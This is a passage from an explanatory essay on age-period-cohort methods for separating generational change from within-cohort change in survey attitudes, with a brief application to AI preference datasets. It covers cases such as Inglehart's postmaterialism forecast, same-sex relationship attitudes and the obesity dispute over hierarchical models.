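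Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, applied such tests to 173,071 respondents from 15 countries in six rounds of the survey, from 2002 to 2012. They treated each country in each round as one group, for a total of 90. When they required loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal, they could compare averages in only 37 groups. A Bayesian method that allows small differences raised the number to 73. Exact equality is probably too strict a standard for real surveys, but the number of comparable groups depends heavily on how much difference a researcher allows.

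Longer series look less comparable. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* tested the survey's full set of value questions with data from 2002 to 2024. Only 17 of the 35 countries that had taken part more than once showed metric invariance over time, and even that is not enough to justify comparing averages. The survey has since shortened and reworded the questions for people who fill in the form themselves. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* warns that scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

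Comparisons between age groups need the same test. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* found that the loadings of a related scale were equal across age groups but the intercepts were not. Young and old respondents with the same values may therefore give different ratings, so part of the gap in their average scores may not reflect a difference in values.

Joining data from separate survey programs can also create false trends. If one program supplied the early years of a series and another the later years, differences between the programs would look like changes over time. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) found that programs covering the same countries disagreed, and it treats its country scores for social liberalism as a ranking rather than a measurement.

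Data can pass the test and still not be comparable across years. If a new interview mode shifts the answers to each question in proportion to that question's loading, the shift will appear in the model as a real change in the value. The test also requires several questions, so it can't be used on a single question, such as the one on same-sex marriage.

### Uneven age bands and survey gaps

When age bands and the gaps between surveys have different widths, the spurious cycles mentioned earlier can appear even if the answers are perfectly comparable. For example, a survey might run every year but report ages in five-year bands starting at 20, 25, 30 and so on. An analyst might label each cohort by subtracting the start of the age band from the survey year. In 2005 the cohorts would be 1985, 1980, 1975 and so on, and in 2006 they would be 1986, 1981, 1976 and so on.

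Suppose we add 2 points to the period effect in every year divisible by five and subtract 2 points from the effect of every cohort whose label is divisible by five. In 2005 the two changes cancel in every age band, and in 2006 neither applies, so the fitted scores stay the same. But the period and cohort effects now show a five-year cycle that nothing in society caused. The data cannot rule this cycle out, so an estimator may return one like it.

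If the original file contains exact ages, an analyst can use single years for both age and date. Otherwise, they can combine the surveys into five-year periods, which loses detail. The smoothing method in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* keeps the yearly data, but because it favors smooth curves, it also tends to flatten real short-lived changes.

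A simpler mistake is to ignore uneven gaps between surveys. The General Social Survey's recent rounds took place in 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2024. If an analyst numbers them 1 to 4, a steady trend will look fastest between 2018 and 2021 and slowest between 2021 and 2022. Leijen and colleagues avoided this by measuring time in their models as years since 2008.

### Ages and dates in preference data

To place a preference judgement in a Lexis table, a developer needs the date of the judgement and the annotator's birth year or exact age. Public datasets often lack this information. Anthropic's widely used dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers marks the preferred conversation in each pair but gives no annotator ages or dates. OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, dates each message but does not give the volunteers' ages. PRISM, which links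 people's ratings of chatbots to a questionnaire about themselves, comes closer because it dates conversations and gives ages in bands, but someone aged 25 to 34 in 2023 could have been born in any year from 1988 to 1998. DICES, a set of safety ratings, groups its raters by named generation, which makes it easy for readers to treat any age difference as a cohort effect.

Without annotators' ages, a change in who annotates can look like a change in values. In the invented example below, annotators choose between a permissive and a cautious answer, and the preferences within each age group stay the same from 2024 to 2026.

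| Age group | Prefer the permissive answer, both years | Share of annotators, 2024 | Share of annotators, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| 35–54 | 65% | 30% | 40% |
| 55 and over | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The overall preference for the permissive answer is:

2024: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.1 × 50 = 72.5%

2026: 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 + 0.3 × 50 = 65%

A developer who saw only the totals would conclude that people had become 7.5 points more cautious in two years. Weighting both collections to the same age mix removes the whole difference, but the developer can do this only if the dataset records ages. Wide age bands can still cause errors, since annotators in the youngest group could be mostly 20 in one collection and mostly 33 in the next.

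Weighting by age corrects only for differences in who answered. The two collections may also have used different instructions, which matter as much as the wording of a survey question. The 2026 annotators will also usually have judged answers from newer models. If they choose blunt answers more often, this may be because models have become better at writing them. Developers can check for this by including the same prompts and answers, with the same instructions, in every collection.

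### A checklist before separating the effects

1. Record each person's birth year and the date of every answer. If privacy rules allow only age bands, use the same narrow bands every time.
2. Keep the full questionnaire for each date, including answer options, instructions, translations and mode. For preference data, also keep the prompts and the versions of the models that wrote the answers.
3. Compare the questionnaires word by word, in the language that respondents saw.
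4. If a question has to change, give the old and new versions to random halves of one sample. Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Changes in Existing Translations* favors continuity in general, but also stresses that a translation must measure what the researchers intended.
5. If the mode changed, look for a similar question in the Centre for Longitudinal Studies' *mode effects database*, which collects published estimates, and see whether the trend would survive an effect of that size.
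6. Check that each sample represents the same population and the same countries, then weight the samples to a common age mix. Compare volunteer samples with a random sample where one exists.
7. For a scale with several questions, test scalar invariance across both years and generations. If one question fails, see whether the trend remains without it.
8. Make the age bands and the periods equally wide, or use exact ages, and enter real dates rather than round numbers.
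9. Mark every change of method on a graph of the results. If the trend depends on a jump at one of those marks, do not treat it as a change in values until other data confirm it.

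## Splitting a trend into generational replacement and change within generations

Once the surveys are comparable, a researcher can ask whether a trend came from people changing their minds or from people with different views taking their place. *Cohort replacement* is the change in a population's average caused by older generations dying and younger ones entering. *Within-cohort change* is the change in the average among people born at the same time. In 1989, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published the most common method for separating the two. It requires only each respondent's answer, survey year and birth year.

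### The calculation

The researcher fits one straight-line regression to all the surveys together:

answer = constant + w × survey year + r × birth year

Here *w* is the yearly change among people with the same birth year, and *r* is the difference, within any one survey, between people born a year apart. The researcher then multiplies each slope by the change in the average of its variable:

within-cohort change = w × (last survey year − first survey year)

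cohort replacement = r × (average birth year in the last survey − average birth year in the first)

In the invented tolerance table, scores rise by 0.2 points per year within each cohort (w) and by 0.3 points with each later birth year (r). The population's score rose by 4.4 points over a decade. Its average age rose by two years in that time, so its average birth year advanced by only eight. Within-cohort change therefore accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of the rise, and cohort replacement for 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

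*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to a General Social Survey question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. It scored the answer "not wrong at all" as 1 and every other answer as 0. For 2002 to 2018, w was 0.0131 and r was 0.0056. Within-cohort change over those 16 years therefore added 0.0131 × 16, or 21.0 percentage points. The average birth year advanced by roughly 14.6 years, so cohort replacement added 0.0056 × 14.6, or 8.2 points.

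These parts add up to 29.2 points, but acceptance rose by only 26.6, so their shares of the rise (78.9% and 30.8%) total more than 100%. The totals differ because a straight line fitted to all the surveys needn't pass through the first and last results. If the mismatch is large, the trend probably wasn't linear, or the first or last survey was unusual.

Firebaugh also adapted an exact method from demography for comparing two surveys. *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change in Nonresponse Bias* (Gummer, 2019) gives the formula. To find within-cohort change, the researcher multiplies the change in each cohort's average answer by the cohort's average share of the population over the two surveys, then adds up the results. To find cohort replacement, the researcher multiplies the change in each cohort's share by its average answer over the two surveys, then adds up those results. The figures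 below are invented.

| Born | Share of population | Acceptance | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 30% → 20% | 40% → 44% | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | −0.1 × 42 = −4.2 |
| 1950–79 | 50% → 50% | 60% → 64% | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0 × 62 = 0 |
| 1980 or later | 20% → 30% | 80% → 84% | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.1 × 82 = 8.2 |
| Everyone | | 58% → 66% | 4 | 4 |

The components in this version always add up to the total change, and each cohort can change by a different amount. But this version needs an average for every cohort in both surveys, so it works badly over long gaps, when some cohorts have died out and others are new.

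### What stays mixed

Neither version solves the identification problem, as Gummer and, separately, Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge. If *a*, *p* and *c* are the age, period and cohort slopes, within-cohort change, w, is a + p, so it mixes ageing with the effect of the times. Cohort replacement, r, is c − a, which is the age gap from a snapshot with its sign reversed, so it mixes lasting differences between cohorts with ageing.

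Aging alone can produce both components. Suppose that people lose 0.3 points of tolerance for each year they age, and that neither period nor birth year has any effect. If the mix of ages stays the same, so does the population's average. Over ten years, the method would still give −3 points of within-cohort change and +3 points of cohort replacement. A reader might conclude that more tolerant new generations were raising the average while some event lowered it, when the only cause was aging.

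Researchers often call within-cohort change the "period effect" and cohort replacement the "cohort effect". Those names are correct only if ageing has no effect, which the regression assumes by leaving age out. A researcher could instead leave out birth year, which assumes no cohort effect, or survey year, which assumes no period effect. When all the effects are straight lines, the three regressions fit equally well. For the tolerance table, they give the three explanations involving ageing, the times and birth year that all fitted it exactly.

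A model that leaves out age also assumes that the age effect has no curvature, which researchers can test. If people became less tolerant until 50 and then stopped changing, each cohort's path would bend when its members reached 50, which would happen in different years for different cohorts. No sum of a survey-year effect and a birth-year effect could match those bends. A researcher can therefore fit a separate term for every survey year and every birth year, then check whether adding the square of age improves the fit. An improvement means that the age effect is curved or that period effects differed between cohorts. Even without an improvement, ageing may still have a straight-line effect of any size.

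### Do people grow more conservative with age?

In *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, Downey concludes that they do not. He combined 53 General Social Survey questions into a scale that estimates how many of 100 questions a person would answer conservatively. The data cover 64,632 respondents from 1972 to 2024.

Older people were more conservative than younger people in every decade, by 3.9 points per ten years of age in the 1970s and by between 2.1 and 2.4 points after 2000. But people born in the same year became slightly more liberal, by 0.82 points a decade. The national average fell by 16.4 points, and Downey attributes 11.8 of these to generational replacement and 4.6 to people changing their minds.

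Like his analysis of views on housing discrimination, this one has no separate term for age, so the 0.82 points combine the effects of ageing and of the times. If events since 1972 had pushed everyone 2 points a decade in the liberal direction, and ageing had pushed people about 1.2 points a decade in the conservative direction, Downey's figures would be the same. In an extreme case, ageing could explain the whole recent gap between old and young, at about 2.2 points a decade, if the times had pushed everyone 3 points a decade in the liberal direction. A push of that size isn't implausible, since the national average fell by about 3 points a decade.

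The extreme case doesn't fit all of Downey's results, however. Conservatism drops steeply between people born in the 1930s and those born in the 1950s, levels off through those born in the 1960s, and then drops again. A straight-line age effect can't produce that pattern, so birth year probably mattered. When Downey fitted the model separately to people born in each decade, no group became more conservative over the whole survey, although people born in the 1950s became slightly more conservative until about 1980. Since the groups were at different ages in any given year, their similar paths are some evidence against a sharp bend in the age effect.

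The results support the conclusion that Americans born in the same year became slightly more liberal on these questions between 1972 and 2024. Whether ageing itself makes people more conservative remains open, but the results may explain why so many people believe it does. A cohort that became 4.6 points more liberal while the country became 16.4 points more liberal would have ended up nearly 12 points more conservative relative to the national average.

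### Inglehart's prediction

Researchers have long been tempted to make forecasts from generation gaps. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed Americans' tolerance of communists and atheists in 1954, and he expected new generations and better education to increase it. Davis, in *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, checked this against surveys from 1972 and 1973. Tolerance had increased, as Stouffer expected, with tolerant answers up by about 23 points. Cohort replacement itself accounted for about 5 of those points and the better education of later cohorts for about 4, so most of the increase came from something else.

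The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a more famous prediction in 1971. Surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1970 asked people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four. Inglehart called people *materialists* if they chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and *postmaterialists* if they chose protecting free speech and giving people more say in government decisions. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25.

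Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, explains the reasoning behind the forecast. People value most what is scarce, and their basic values are largely fixed by adulthood. Older Europeans had grown up when survival was uncertain, but the youngest had known only postwar prosperity and the welfare state. If each cohort kept its values, postmaterialists would become about as numerous as materialists over the next four decades, as the oldest cohorts died.

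The gap could instead have been an age effect, which Inglehart calls a life-cycle effect, in which case society wouldn't change. He accepted that a single survey couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

By 2006 the data covered 35 years. The cohorts' values had swung with the economy, especially with inflation, but the cohorts had not become more materialist overall, and most were slightly more postmaterialist than at the start. In the early 1970s there were four materialists for every postmaterialist in the six countries. By 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead in Western Europe. The last two points in the cohort series come from a different survey program, which makes the exact figures less certain, but the switch alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

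So the prediction came true. Inglehart also wrote that the cohort data showed "no evidence whatever of life-cycle effects", but the data can't rule out such effects. A flat line for a cohort means that a + p is close to zero. Ageing might have made people more materialist while growing security made them less so. Inglehart argued that period effects cancel out in the long run, but his own theory holds that lasting prosperity spreads postmaterialist values. The data do rule out the outcome that would have proved his forecast wrong, in which the young people of 1970 ended up with values like their grandparents'.

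The later surveys also showed a limit to the forecast. Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the two decades before them, and perhaps slightly less. The 1970 gap could not have shown this, because the younger group were then small children or not yet born. Inglehart blamed the stall on rising inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. The gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts had shrunk to less than half its original size, and he expected replacement to stop changing society's values within about two decades unless security began to rise again.

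### How much had adults changed?

Tormos (2012), in *Valores postmaterialistas y aprendizaje político adulto*, questioned whether replacement had been the main cause. He used a method that Inglehart had developed with Paul Abramson to estimate what the population's score would have been if everyone alive in 1970 had stayed alive and nobody new had joined. For each later survey, the researcher takes the current score of each original cohort and weights it by that cohort's size in 1970. Subtracting this estimate from the real population's score gives the effect of replacement.

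Abramson and Inglehart had first tried this on data from 1970 to 1984. The real population became more postmaterialist and the imaginary one didn't, so replacement seemed to explain the whole trend. But those years included an economic crisis and high inflation, which pushed every cohort toward materialism. When Tormos extended the series to 1999, the imaginary population became more postmaterialist too. He fitted trend lines to both and estimated that within-cohort change made up 63% to 76% of the rise.

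The range comes from different rules for dropping the oldest cohorts once few of their members were left. Postmaterialists tend to be richer and better educated, so they live longer. An old cohort can therefore become more postmaterialist without anyone in it changing their mind. This problem can affect any estimate of within-cohort change, because deaths, migration and refusals change who is left to answer.

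Tormos's percentages also depend heavily on his trend lines. He scored each group by subtracting its percentage of materialists from its percentage of postmaterialists. The population's score rose by about 15 points between the first and last surveys, from −27.6 to −12.3, but the fitted line rises by 26.8. Applying the 1970 weights to the cohort scores he reports for those two surveys raises the imaginary population's score by only about 4 points, which is roughly a quarter of the real change, compared with the two thirds or more he gets from the trend lines.

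The two answers differ because the cohorts didn't follow a straight line. For people born between 1946 and 1954, the scores were:

| 1970 | 1981 | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −27 | +3 | −12 |

Every cohort from the 1970 survey rose by 20 to 30 points between 1981 and 1989. Tormos was therefore right that adults' priorities can change a great deal, and that a window ending in 1984 was a poor basis for claiming otherwise. His evidence for a steady upward trend within cohorts is weaker. Generational replacement was slow but consistent in direction, while change within cohorts was often much larger and reversed more than once. Splitting the trend over a single decade could therefore give very different answers about which mattered more, depending on the decade.

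### From values to votes

In their 2019 book *Cultural Backlash*, Inglehart and Pippa Norris extended the theory to elections. They argued that older, socially conservative cohorts were losing their majority and therefore turning to authoritarian-populist parties. This shift should be temporary, since younger cohorts would eventually replace the older ones.

Schäfer (2021), in *Cultural Backlash?*, repeated many of the analyses and found little support for this. The cohorts were much less divided than the book suggested. On the book's 0-to-100 scale of authoritarian values, the estimate was 69.3 for people born before 1946 and 62.9 for those born after 1979. Norris and Inglehart's graphs made the generations look opposed because they had rescaled the answers to set the overall average at zero, which puts some groups below zero and others above it, however similar they are. On the original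 scale, every cohort on average agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

The voting results fit the forecast even less well. In Schäfer's simplest comparison, the cohorts hardly differed in their support for authoritarian-populist parties. After he controlled for characteristics such as education and occupation, younger cohorts were more likely to vote for these parties than older ones. Opposition to immigration had a statistically significant effect on the vote, but authoritarian values did not. So even an accurate forecast of the values in the book would have predicted election results poorly.

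Schäfer concludes that populism is probably here to stay. However, his voting analysis uses only one round of the European Social Survey. Like Inglehart's 1970 data, it covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether younger voters will keep supporting populist parties as they age.

### Same-sex relationships: three phases of one trend

American attitudes to same-sex relationships changed much faster than generational replacement alone could have changed them. The sociologist Dawn Baunach used the General Social Survey to split the 1988–2006 trend in support for same-sex marriage into generational replacement and change within cohorts. According to Kranjac and Wagmiller's summary, later cohorts were more accepting than earlier ones and all cohorts became more accepting over time, but the change within cohorts contributed much more to the trend. The last survey she used was the first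 to omit the word "should" from the question, so the exact split may be slightly off.

Kranjac and Wagmiller used the question about sexual relations, which goes back further, and divided 1973 to 2018 into three phases. The changes below are in percentage points. Each row comes from its own regression, so the changes for the three phases don't add up exactly to the last row.

| Phase | Total change | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement |
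|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

They read the first phase as the beginning of the later change. More accepting cohorts were already entering the population, but existing cohorts were becoming less accepting, which hid the effect. This may be right, but the method also produces two parts of similar size and opposite sign when ageing is the only effect. The figures for 1973 to 1991 could therefore come from a society in which people simply became less accepting as they got older.

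The later phases show that this can't fully explain the trend. People born in the same year became less accepting by 0.26 points a year in the first phase and more accepting by 1.31 points a year in the last. If the effect of ageing stayed the same, the effect of the times must have shifted by 1.57 points a year between those two phases. A researcher can establish that shift without knowing how large either effect was, because it is a change in the trend's slope, or curvature.

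The finding that most of the change after 1991 happened within cohorts doesn't depend on how Kranjac and Wagmiller scored the answers. In two other versions of their model, within-cohort change made up 52% to 60% of the rise between 1991 and 2002 and 78% to 83% of the rise between 2002 and 2018. The reasons for this change are much less certain. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that the legalization of same-sex marriage, a public debate that had moved from morality to civil rights, and more contact with openly gay people contributed, but they don't test these explanations. They also call the dates they used to divide the periods arbitrary.

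When the researchers controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the estimated effect of cohort replacement fell by 46% for the whole period and by 60% to 70% within the separate phases. Much of the difference between cohorts was therefore associated with differences in these characteristics. If new cohorts stop becoming better educated or less religious, replacement may add less to the trend than it has in the past.

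Someone who used the generation gap in 1991 to forecast acceptance would have predicted a rise of about 7 points by 2018, because replacement had been adding about 0.27 points a year. Acceptance actually rose by more than 43 points, so the forecast would have been right about the direction but missed about five sixths of the change.

### The fall since 2022

More recently, even the predicted direction of change has been wrong. Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that opposition to same-sex relations in the General Social Survey fell by almost 50 points after 1990 but has risen slightly since 2020. In his model, which again leaves out age, the rise appears as a change over time rather than between cohorts. The survey also changed its interviewing methods in 2021, so this small rise would be weak evidence by itself.

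Other polls make the recent decline more convincing. Gallup's figure for moral acceptance fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 62% in 2026. Support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 65% over the same four years. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for the latest poll, which interviewed 1,001 adults. Chance could explain much of the change in a single year, but it is unlikely to explain four low results in a row on the moral question. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* (2025), which draws on a separate series, reports that support for laws protecting LGBTQ people from discrimination fell from 80% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, still 4 points higher than in 2015.

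The generation gap persisted during the decline. Gallup (2024) found that 72% of the youngest adults considered same-sex relations morally acceptable, compared with 67% of the middle group and 57% of the oldest. Replacement would have added about 2 points between 2022 and 2026 if it had continued at the 2002 to 2018 rate of about half a point a year. Since Gallup's figure fell by 9 points, within-cohort change must have been about −11 points. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a different question in a different survey.

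Gallup attributes most of the recent decline in that average to Republicans, while Democrats and independents have changed little. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 46% in 2024, and Baptist News Global reports that it fell even among the party's youngest voters. By 2026, overall Republican support was 37%. Some of this may reflect people joining or leaving the party, although that wouldn't explain the national fall. A decomposition that uses only survey year and birth year would spread the decline across everyone and would not show that the period effect was far larger among Republicans.

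If an AI developer had used this trend in 2022 to set a system's values slightly ahead of public opinion, the system would have been further from public opinion by 2026. Young people are still more accepting than older people, so the forecast may still come true. But at half a point a year, replacement alone would take about 18 years to return acceptance from 62% to 71%, assuming new cohorts are as accepting as the earlier pattern suggests and nobody else changes their mind.

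## Estimators that return a single answer

Splitting a trend into cohort replacement and within-cohort change leaves ageing mixed into both parts. Several statistical methods return separate estimates for age, period and cohort from the same survey data. If those estimates were right, an analyst could use them to judge whether today's young people are likely to keep their values. But each method selects one point on the solution line, where every combination of slopes fits the data equally well. The methods differ in how they select that point and in how easily a reader can notice that a choice was made.

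The invented tolerance table serves as a test case. Its data determine only that a + p is 0.2 points a year and p + c is 0.5. The slopes below are in the order (a, p, c), so (0, 0.2, 0.3) is the explanation with no age effect.

### Setting two groups equal

The sociologist Karen Mason and colleagues proposed the oldest of these methods in 1973. It gives every age group, survey year and cohort its own coefficient, so each effect can take any shape. The slopes are still unidentified, so the analyst adds one constraint that two neighbouring groups have the same effect. The analyst might assume that people born around 1960 and around 1970 don't differ in any lasting way. The software can then estimate everything else.

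The assumption concerns only two groups out of many, but it determines the whole answer in the tolerance table. The effects there are straight lines, so setting two neighbouring cohorts equal makes all cohorts equal and gives (−0.3, 0.5, 0). Setting two neighbouring age groups equal gives (0, 0.2, 0.3), and setting two neighbouring survey years equal gives (0.2, 0, 0.5). When effects are curved, the answer also depends on which pair is set equal. Andrew Bell's *Age Period Cohort analysis: a review of what we should and shouldn't do* (2020) points out that changing which categories are equal can change the results enormously while the fit stays identical.

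Willard Rodgers objected in 1982 that even a slight error in the constraint can distort every estimate. Suppose the true slopes in the tolerance table are (−0.25, 0.45, 0.05), so that people born ten years apart differ by only half a point out of 100. An analyst who treats two such cohorts as equal gets every slope wrong by 0.05 a year, which adds up to 3 points between the oldest and youngest cohorts, born 60 years apart. The error is much larger with narrower groups. If the two cohorts were born one year apart and differed by half a point, treating them as equal would make every slope wrong by 0.5 a year, or 30 points over the same 60 years. Sampling error alone could easily produce a half-point difference between two single-year cohorts.

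Herbert Smith, William Mason and Stephen Fienberg replied to Rodgers by defending the method for researchers who have outside knowledge to justify the constraint. The tuberculosis analysis is a good example. Bell reports that Mason and Smith had theoretical reasons for assuming that the two youngest age groups, children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14, had the same age effect. That is a fair defence of the tuberculosis study, but the method is still just as sensitive to small errors in the outside knowledge. The defence is also weaker for studies of moral attitudes, since few theories of those are precise enough to imply that people of 30 and 35 have exactly the same age effect.

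With an equality constraint, other researchers can at least see the assumption and dispute it. The assumption is harder to see when it comes from how an analyst groups the data. Bell notes that relabelling all 18-year-olds as 19 is enough to break the exact link between age, year and birth year, so that ordinary software will produce estimates for all three. Combining single years of age with five-year cohorts has the same effect, and many sociologists do this by convention.

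### The intrinsic estimator

The *intrinsic estimator* replaces the analyst's choice of groups with a mathematical rule. The statistician Wenjiang Fu introduced it in 2000 and developed it further with the sociologists Yang Yang and Kenneth Land. It finds all the sets of coefficients that fit the data best, then takes the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

Applying the rule to the three slopes in the tolerance table means minimizing:

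(0.2 − p)² + p² + (0.5 − p)²

The sum of squares is smallest at p = 0.7 ÷ 3, which gives about (−0.03, 0.23, 0.27). Its value there is 0.127, compared with 0.130 for the explanation with no age effect, 0.29 for the one with no period effect and 0.34 for the one with no cohort effect. Using squares is itself a convention. Minimizing the sum of absolute values instead would give exactly (0, 0.2, 0.3), and an analyst would report that ageing has no effect.

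The real intrinsic estimator minimizes the sum of the squared coefficients of all the separate groups, rather than of the three slopes, so its answer also depends on the number of groups. A slope that runs across many groups adds more to this sum because the groups at either end have large coefficients. The tolerance table has four age groups and four survey years but seven cohorts, so the estimator shrinks the cohort slope most and returns slopes of about (−0.21, 0.41, 0.09) for age, period and cohort. With two age groups and seven surveys of the same society, it would return about (−0.10, 0.30, 0.20), and the estimated cohort slope would more than double even though the underlying trends were the same.

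Yang, Land and colleagues, who developed the intrinsic estimator, argued in 2008 that it gives estimates with little random variation, that it did better on simulated data than models with equality constraints, and that it removes the influence of how an analyst sets up the data. They also called it unbiased. Fosse and Winship (2018) report in *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects* that researchers have since used it to study subjects from heart disease to social trust.

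"Unbiased" here means only that if researchers applied the estimator to many samples, the average result would equal the result for the whole population. That result can still be far from the true effects of age, period and cohort, because it is just the point on the solution line that satisfies the rule. Fosse and Winship show that a family of estimators shares this property and the low variance, although its members can give very different answers. In 2013 the sociologist Liying Luo used simulated data and found that the intrinsic estimator performs badly when the true effects don't satisfy its constraint.

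Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, found that the estimator's conclusions also depend on the *coding scheme*, which is the analyst's choice of baseline for comparing groups. The baseline can be the average of all groups, the first group or the last. In an ordinary regression, this choice changes the coefficients but not the conclusions. The intrinsic estimator, however, picks the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, and changing the baseline changes which set that is.

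The tolerance table shows how large the change can be. Comparing groups with the average gives the (−0.21, 0.41, 0.09) above. Comparing them with the first group, and counting the regression's constant as one of the coefficients, gives about (−0.10, 0.30, 0.20). Comparing them with the last group gives about (−0.34, 0.54, −0.04), which makes later cohorts appear slightly less tolerant than earlier ones instead of more tolerant.

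Luo and her coauthors found the same kind of reversal in published research. They reanalyzed an example that the estimator's developers had used, a vocabulary test that the General Social Survey gave Americans between 1976 and 2000. The results below come from the 2014 working paper.

| Baseline | Effect of age | Effect of period | Effect of cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all groups | Scores rise, then fall from about 60 | A modest fall until the late 1980s, then a sharp rise | Little trend |
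| First group | Scores rise, then fall from the thirties | A steady rise | Later cohorts score lower |
| Last group | Scores rise throughout life | A sharp fall, then no change | Later cohorts score higher |

In another of their examples, death rates among American women, the estimated period effect after 1975 either rose sharply or stayed flat, depending on the coding scheme. The estimated death rate for the cohort born from 1870 to 1874 was either 2.74 or 1.65 times the average. A third example, trust in other people, was less sensitive, but a published finding that trust had risen across cohorts born between 1892 and 1942 disappeared when they used the first group as the baseline. Their mathematical appendix proves that every point on the solution line is the intrinsic estimator's answer under some coding scheme.

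Land and colleagues responded in 2016 that only comparison with the average defines the intrinsic estimator, and they called the alternatives "pseudo-IE estimators". That settles what the name refers to but doesn't fully determine the result, because the analyst must still leave one category out of the calculation, and Luo and colleagues found that the choice of category affects the answer. The definition is also no reason to expect real societies to follow the rule, and Fosse and Winship know of no social, biological or cultural theory that implies it. They describe two related estimators whose constraints are less sensitive and easier to interpret, but give the same warning about those.

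### Hierarchical models

Yang and Land proposed another method in 2006, the *hierarchical age-period-cohort model*. It borrows a structure that education researchers use for pupils in schools. Each respondent belongs to a survey year and a cohort, and each of these shifts its members' answers up or down. The model estimates the effect of age freely, as a smooth curve. It treats the year and cohort shifts as *random effects*, draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero. This makes large shifts unlikely, so the year and cohort estimates shrink toward zero.

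Yang and Land argued that putting age at one level of the model and period and cohort at another avoids the identification problem. They also thought that including the square of age helped. The structure makes some sense, because people interviewed in the same year share influences that the model should allow for. But age still equals interview year minus birth year, whatever level each variable is at.

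The shrinkage selects an answer. Suppose the true slopes in the tolerance table are (0, 0.2, 0.3). The cohorts were born between 1940 and 2000, so their effects run from −9 to +9 points. The surveys cover only 30 years, so the period effects run from −3 to +3. The slopes (−0.3, 0.5, 0) fit the data equally well, but with them the cohort effects disappear and the period effects run from −7.5 to +7.5. The age slope also changes, which isn't penalized because the model doesn't shrink age. The squared period and cohort effects add up to 272 for the true slopes and 125 for the alternative, so the shrinkage pushes the estimates toward the alternative, which has no cohort slope.

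Surveys usually cover a much shorter span than their respondents' birth years, so this tendency is common. Luo and Hodges proved that when a model treats only one of the three effects as random, the estimated slope of that effect is exactly zero whatever the data. In the tolerance table, treating age as random would give (0, 0.2, 0.3), treating period as random would give (0.2, 0, 0.5), and treating cohort as random would give (−0.3, 0.5, 0). Equality constraints gave the same three answers.

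When both period and cohort have random effects, as in Yang and Land's model, the estimates depend on how curved the true effects are. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which only birth year had an effect. They kept the slope of that effect constant and increased its curvature in steps, generating 100 datasets at each step. With no curvature, the software wrongly assigned the cohort trend to age and period in all 100 datasets. With strong curvature, it gave the right answer in all 100. The results in between were erratic, with the right answer in 80 datasets at one setting, 2 at a setting with more curvature, and 90 at the next. At these middle settings, the calculation has two competing solutions, and the software's starting values determine which one it reaches.

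Their analysis of 46,591 Americans' descriptions of their own politics gave different results depending on which effects were treated as random. With random age effects, conservatism grew substantially between 1974 and 2014, later cohorts were less conservative, and age made little difference. With random period and cohort effects, people became more conservative as they got older, and the country was more liberal from the 1980s to the 2000s than in the 1970s or the 2010s. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same survey either that ageing makes people more conservative or that it doesn't, depending on a technical setting.

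### The dispute over obesity

The longest argument about hierarchical models concerns obesity. In *Do Birth Cohorts Matter?*, Reither, Hauser and Yang (2009) applied one to 1.7 million responses to American health surveys from 1976 to 2002 and concluded that period effects were mainly responsible for the rise in obesity. If so, something was making people of all ages heavier. A cohort effect would suggest that habits formed in childhood were the cause, and that programs for children would do more good.

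Bell and Jones (2014), in *Don't birth cohorts matter?*, tested whether the hierarchical model could separate a cohort trend from a period trend. They simulated a population in which later cohorts were more likely to be obese, there was no period trend, and the age effect was stronger than in the original study. They fitted the model to 1,000 simulated datasets for each of three ways of grouping the cohorts. Typically, the fitted model replaced the cohort trend with a false period trend and underestimated the age effect. The graphs closely resembled those in the original study. Bell and Jones concluded only that either a cohort trend or a period trend could have produced the original study's data, not that the study was wrong.

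Reither, Masters and colleagues (2015) defended the model in *Should age-period-cohort studies return to the methodologies of the 1970s?* According to Bell and Jones's summary, they argued that it fails only when period or cohort effects are exactly linear, and that this never happens in real life. They also advised researchers to first use model fit statistics to check that the data require all three effects.

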